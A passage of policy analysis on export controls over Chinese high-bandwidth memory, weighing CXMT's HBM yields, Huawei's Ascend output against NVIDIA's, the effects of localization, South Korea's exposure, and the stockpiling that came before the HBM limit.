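Slow bonding machines still limit output, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* predicts that stacking speed and yield will hold back Chinese HBM. But if 65% of CXMT's HBM dies fail before stacking, better bonding machines won't solve most of the problem, and restrictions on those machines won't be the main cause of the shortage.

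Among export controls on memory, those on flash manufacturing tools do the least to limit AI training. They might slow YMTC, including its work on DRAM and wafer bonding, but a shortage of 232-layer flash would not stop a training run.

### The case for and against memory controls

Supporters of the controls point to how far Huawei trails NVIDIA. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei could make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would have only 4% of NVIDIA's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. That estimate probably overstates how much production the controls prevented, because it assumes that all leading-edge logic capacity could go to Ascends.

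A training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would take only 11% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. By that measure, the HBM shortage restricts how many large runs China can do at once, and how many users it can serve, more than its ability to do a single run. Comparing Huawei's output with NVIDIA's doesn't show what China can train, because NVIDIA supplies customers around the world.

Supporters can reply that the rated speeds of Huawei's accelerators overstate what they can do. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and returned to NVIDIA. But software seems to have been a major cause, and limiting Huawei's memory doesn't stop it from improving its software.

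Critics often say that export controls encourage China to replace foreign suppliers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce forecast that Chinese companies would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. CXMT's HBM partly supports this criticism, since Chinese designers would prefer foreign stacks if they could get them.

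However, a larger market share can come from fewer imports and doesn't necessarily mean that China has more accelerators. China has also been slow to replace foreign HBM. When CXMT was at HBM2, ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* argued that a lack of equipment would continue to hold Chinese HBM back. CXMT has since moved to HBM3E, but its yields are still too low for it to replace the stacks Huawei used to import.

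South Korea bears much of the risk from export controls. Li, Anderson and colleagues warn in *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck* that inconsistent or poorly coordinated controls could weaken the country's cooperation. During the current shortage, Samsung and SK hynix can sell the HBM they would have sold to China to other customers, but losing Chinese customers will cost them more if demand for HBM falls. The companies are more concerned about equipment for their Chinese plants.

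AI Frontiers recommends imposing future controls with minimal warning, even if that loses some allied support, because Chinese companies stockpiled so much before the HBM limit. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the last month before the limit, enough for about 700,000 910Cs after packaging losses, which is a strong reason to restrict finished goods quickly. Surprise is less useful for controls on chipmaking machines, because CXMT has already bought many of them and Japanese and Dutch suppliers can keep selling others until their own governments act.
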